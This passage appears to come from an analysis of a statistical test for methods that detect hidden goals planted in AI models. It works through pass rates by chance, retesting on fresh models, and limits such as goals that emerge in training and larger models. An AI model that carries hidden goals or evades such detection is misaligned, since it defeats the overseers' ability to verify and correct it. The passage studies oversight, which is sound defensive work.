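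Repeated attempts could also undermine the test. If 20 teams each entered a method that missed 1% of hidden goals, there would be a 63% chance that at least one passed the 300-model test by luck. Making each successful method pass again on a fresh set of models would reduce that chance to about 5%. But a method that missed only 0.1% of hidden goals would then have a 55% chance of passing both rounds. Using 473 models in each round and allowing one miss in each would raise that to 84%.

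Even so, the 95% confidence applies only to models and goals like the ones in the test. It doesn't cover goals that emerge on their own during training, or the larger models that a higher cap would allow. The test also wouldn't detect an AI that had no hidden goal but did great harm by mistake. More trials of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't address any of these limitations.

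The survey could cover part of the gap by having alignment specialists judge whether the planted goals were realistic enough to justify the next cap, which they could do better than any statistical formula. But they would have seen the test results before answering, so their opinion wouldn't be a fully independent check on the test.
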